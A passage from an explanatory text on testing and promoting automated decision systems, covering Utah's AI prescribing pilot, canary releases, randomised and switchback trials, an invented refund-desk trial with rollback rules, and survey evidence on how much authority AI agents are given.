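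After five months, doctors were still reviewing every case. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Doctors agreed with 91% of the proposed renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the rest. They agreed with 69% of the escalations and considered the others too cautious. Overall, they agreed with the system in about 85% of cases.

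The doctors judged each renewal on information the system had gathered. If it failed to ask about a new symptom, the reviewer probably wouldn't know about it either, so the true share of safe renewals may be below 91%. The 91% is also well below the 99.2% match with doctors' treatment plans that the company had reported from 500 urgent care cases, though that was a different task.

As reported, the system is promoted after a set number of reviews, not for reaching a required score. At the five-month rate, 250 proposed renewals would include about 22 that a doctor would not have approved without more information. Even if all 250 were faultless, the true fault rate could still be as high as 1.2%. The state's medical licensing board asked for the pilot to stop in April, arguing that a renewal requires a fresh clinical judgement. The state replied that doctors were still checking every recommendation.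 The published figures do not include patient outcomes.

### Canary releases and randomised trials

In a canary release, named after the birds that miners took underground to warn them of gas, the candidate system handles a small share of cases. Engineers watch those cases for crashes, errors and complaints. If nothing goes wrong, they raise the share, perhaps from 1% to 5% and then to 25%.

A canary release is good at catching obvious harm, but it measures the candidate's effect badly if the cases sent to the candidate are not chosen at random. Many companies start with their own employees, because mistakes there do less damage and someone can correct them. Employees rarely make fraudulent refund claims against their own company, so the shop would learn little about fraud among its customers from a low rate among employees.

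In a *randomised live trial*, a lottery decides which cases go to the candidate, and the incumbent keeps the rest as a held-back group.

effect = average outcome in the candidate's group − average outcome in the held-back group

Only the trial measures the effect directly. Each case has just one observed outcome, but the lottery makes the two groups alike apart from chance, so the held-back group shows what would have happened to the candidate's group under the incumbent. The other methods rely on assumptions about the missing outcomes, such as that refused requests resemble approved ones or that a simulated customer behaves like a real one. The trial also captures effects that nobody thought to list. In the Zurich hospital, the model still ranked patients sensibly, and only the comparison with a control group showed that the reminder calls had no effect.

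Sending the program a small share of requests is safer but measures its effect less precisely. Suppose a trial covers 30,000 requests and about 4% end in a false claim that the shop pays. If the program handles 5% of the requests, the margin of error on the difference in that rate between the two groups is about one percentage point. With an even split, it is less than half that. A shop can therefore use a 5% share to look for large problems and a larger share later to measure a modest improvement.

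### When the two groups affect each other

The comparison assumes that decisions in one group don't affect the other. In an invented example, a delivery company tests a new way of assigning couriers on half of its orders. Before the trial, orders took 30 minutes on average. The new method assigns the nearest couriers to its own orders, which now average 25 minutes, and the other orders average 35 because they get whoever is left. The trial shows a gain of ten minutes. If the company then used the new method for every order, the average would return to 30 minutes because it has no more couriers than before.

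Statisticians call this a *spillover*. It can also make the refund program look less useful than it is. If the program takes over enough requests, the staff have more time for the ones they still handle and make fewer mistakes, so results in the held-back group improve.

One remedy is to randomise larger units. The delivery company could run the new method in some towns and the old one in others, since couriers rarely cross between them. If it has only one city, it can alternate the two methods by time period, a design called a *switchback* trial. The steps are:

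1. Divide two weeks into periods of two hours, which gives 168.
2. Pair each period in the first week with the same hours on the same weekday in the second.
3. Toss a coin for each pair to decide which week gets the new method.
4. Ignore the first half hour of each period, because couriers are still finishing orders from the previous one.
5. Compare the average delivery times of the 84 periods under each method.

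The sample size is then 168 periods, however many orders they contain. If the average time varies between periods by about four minutes, the margin of error is about 1.2 minutes either way, and pairing the periods usually reduces it. Choosing by coin flip matters because any system looks better in quiet hours. The FAA's controllers also switched between ERAM and the old system, but at first they used ERAM only on the overnight shift.

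Alternating works only if the effects fade quickly. Customers who learn in one week that the refund program pays small claims without checks will remember it the next week, when the staff are back in charge. A shop worried about this would do better to compare separate countries or brands, but few shops have enough of them for a precise result.

### A 5% trial at the refund desk

Suppose the program has met its exit criteria and passed through the advice and approval steps. The shop lets it decide alone for a random 5% of customers, or about 25 requests a day, for sixty working days. It leaves out foreign-currency orders, where the program might refund ten times the price.

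The program will approve about 21 of the 25 requests, at an average of £40, so it should pay out about £850 a day. The shop caps the daily total at £1,500 and sends any requests beyond that to the staff. It still counts those requests in the program's group, because moving them to the other group would undo the random assignment. The cap limits the loss from a fault to £1,500 before somebody sees it the next day.

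The forecast for the program's 1,500 requests follows from the shadow run. The ranges allow for chance. (The live results are invented.)

| In 1,500 requests | Forecast | Range that fits the forecast | Live result |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims paid | 76 | 57 to 95 | 108 |
| Complaints | 56 | 41 to 71 | 54 |

The complaints match, so customers seem to treat the program's refusals much like the staff's, but the fraud does not match. Over the same sixty days, the staff paid false claims on 4.0% of their requests, the usual rate, while the program paid them on 7.2%. A general rise in fraud would have shown up in both groups, so the cause is either an error in the forecast or customers' response to the program.

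The program may still be saving the shop money. It was forecast to save about £3.50 a request, mostly by turning away fewer honest customers, and the 32 extra false claims cost only about 85p a request. But if customers are learning which claims it pays without question, the number of false claims will grow. The shop should check whether the 108 claims come from repeat claimants or cluster just below one of the program's limits.

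The fraud figures take about six months to settle, so the shop should keep the share at 5% until then, even if the complaint figures look good.

### What sends the program back

The shop should write the rules for going back before the trial starts, while nobody has a success to defend.

- **Stop at once:** the program pays the same refund twice, pays more than the customer spent, or decides a request outside its class.
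- **Stop when the count passes the range:** more than 95 false claims paid or more than 71 complaints in the 1,500 requests. Managers who check every day need stricter limits for the early days.
- **Qualify again:** the supplier changes the model, the shop changes its refund policy, or a field disappears from the order record.

In this example, the shop returns the program to shadow mode because of 108 false claims. The staff take over its customers, and the shop tests each correction on new requests.

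Zhao and colleagues recommend similar rules for agents that run online services. They would make promotions reversible, returning an agent to shadow mode if its unsupported actions increase or the data it can see changes. The rule about changes to the model is easy to neglect. In a commentary on the Utah pilot quoted by TechTarget, Michelle Mello of Stanford warned that once a system is in place, its supplier may be able to change it substantially with much less scrutiny than it first received.

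Withdrawing the program also requires enough staff to take over its work. When the program handles 5% of requests, the staff take back only 25 a day, which adds little work. If it handles 95% and each employee can decide 50 requests a day, the desk needs half of one employee's time for normal work but ten employees on the day it withdraws the program. The shop should therefore keep most of its staff until the fraud figures for the widest step have settled. Deciding the random 5% of requests that stay with people for monitoring also keeps a few employees in practice.

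### How AI agents are getting authority

There is far more published advice on giving AI agents authority than evidence about what happens when they get it. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on practice, based on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of people building agents between April and November 2025. Among the 60 deployed or pilot systems whose builders answered the question, 68% ran fewer than ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% ran fewer than five. Many of the interviewed teams limited their agents further, for example by giving them read-only access.

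Most teams (74% of the 31 that answered the question) judged their agents by having people check the output, and only 39% of respondents had compared their agent with existing software or staff. Given what Jabbour and colleagues found, people who check answers they have already seen will miss some of the errors. Two interviewed teams partly addressed this by having a second AI model score each answer, sending the doubtful ones to experts, and having people check a random sample of the confident ones.

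These figures show how much authority builders gave their agents, but little about how well the agents performed. Pan and colleagues recruited largely through their own contacts and warn against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. Agents have also become much more capable since 2025, so the step counts may already be out of date.

Zheng and colleagues recommend rating what an agent can do and what it may do on separate five-level scales. The first rating sets an upper limit on the second, and reviewers then lower the permitted level until they find the risk acceptable. If the risk is still too high at the lowest level, where a person starts every task, the company has to redesign the agent. At the third level the agent carries out whole tasks, but either a person must approve its actions or the company must be able to undo them or limit the harm. Zheng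 and colleagues expect most agents to stay at the first three levels, and they describe an agent at their own company that they deliberately hold below its capability. They have not published a comparison of outcomes at different levels.

Other advice from 2026 mostly recommends *graduated autonomy*, in which an organisation relaxes its approval rules as an agent proves reliable but keeps them for actions that are risky or hard to undo. Koch and Wellbrock suggest first letting an agent only read, then letting it prepare work for approval, and then letting it handle standard cases alone and escalate everything else. This advice is sensible and resembles how companies treat new employees, but nobody giving it has tested whether organisations that follow the steps have fewer serious failures than those that skip some.

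Zhao and colleagues found little evidence of outcomes even in a heavily measured technical field. They examined 22 systems that use language models to help run online services. Fourteen only advised engineers, six could investigate with read-only access, and two could make changes. One of those two was supported by a user study and the other by tests in interactive environments, but neither had been tested in a controlled comparison in live use. They rank a shadow run alongside a user study, as evidence that people can use a system but not that it improves results. Their counterexample is Narya, which chooses from a bounded set of repairs and whose developers ran nine experiments in production.
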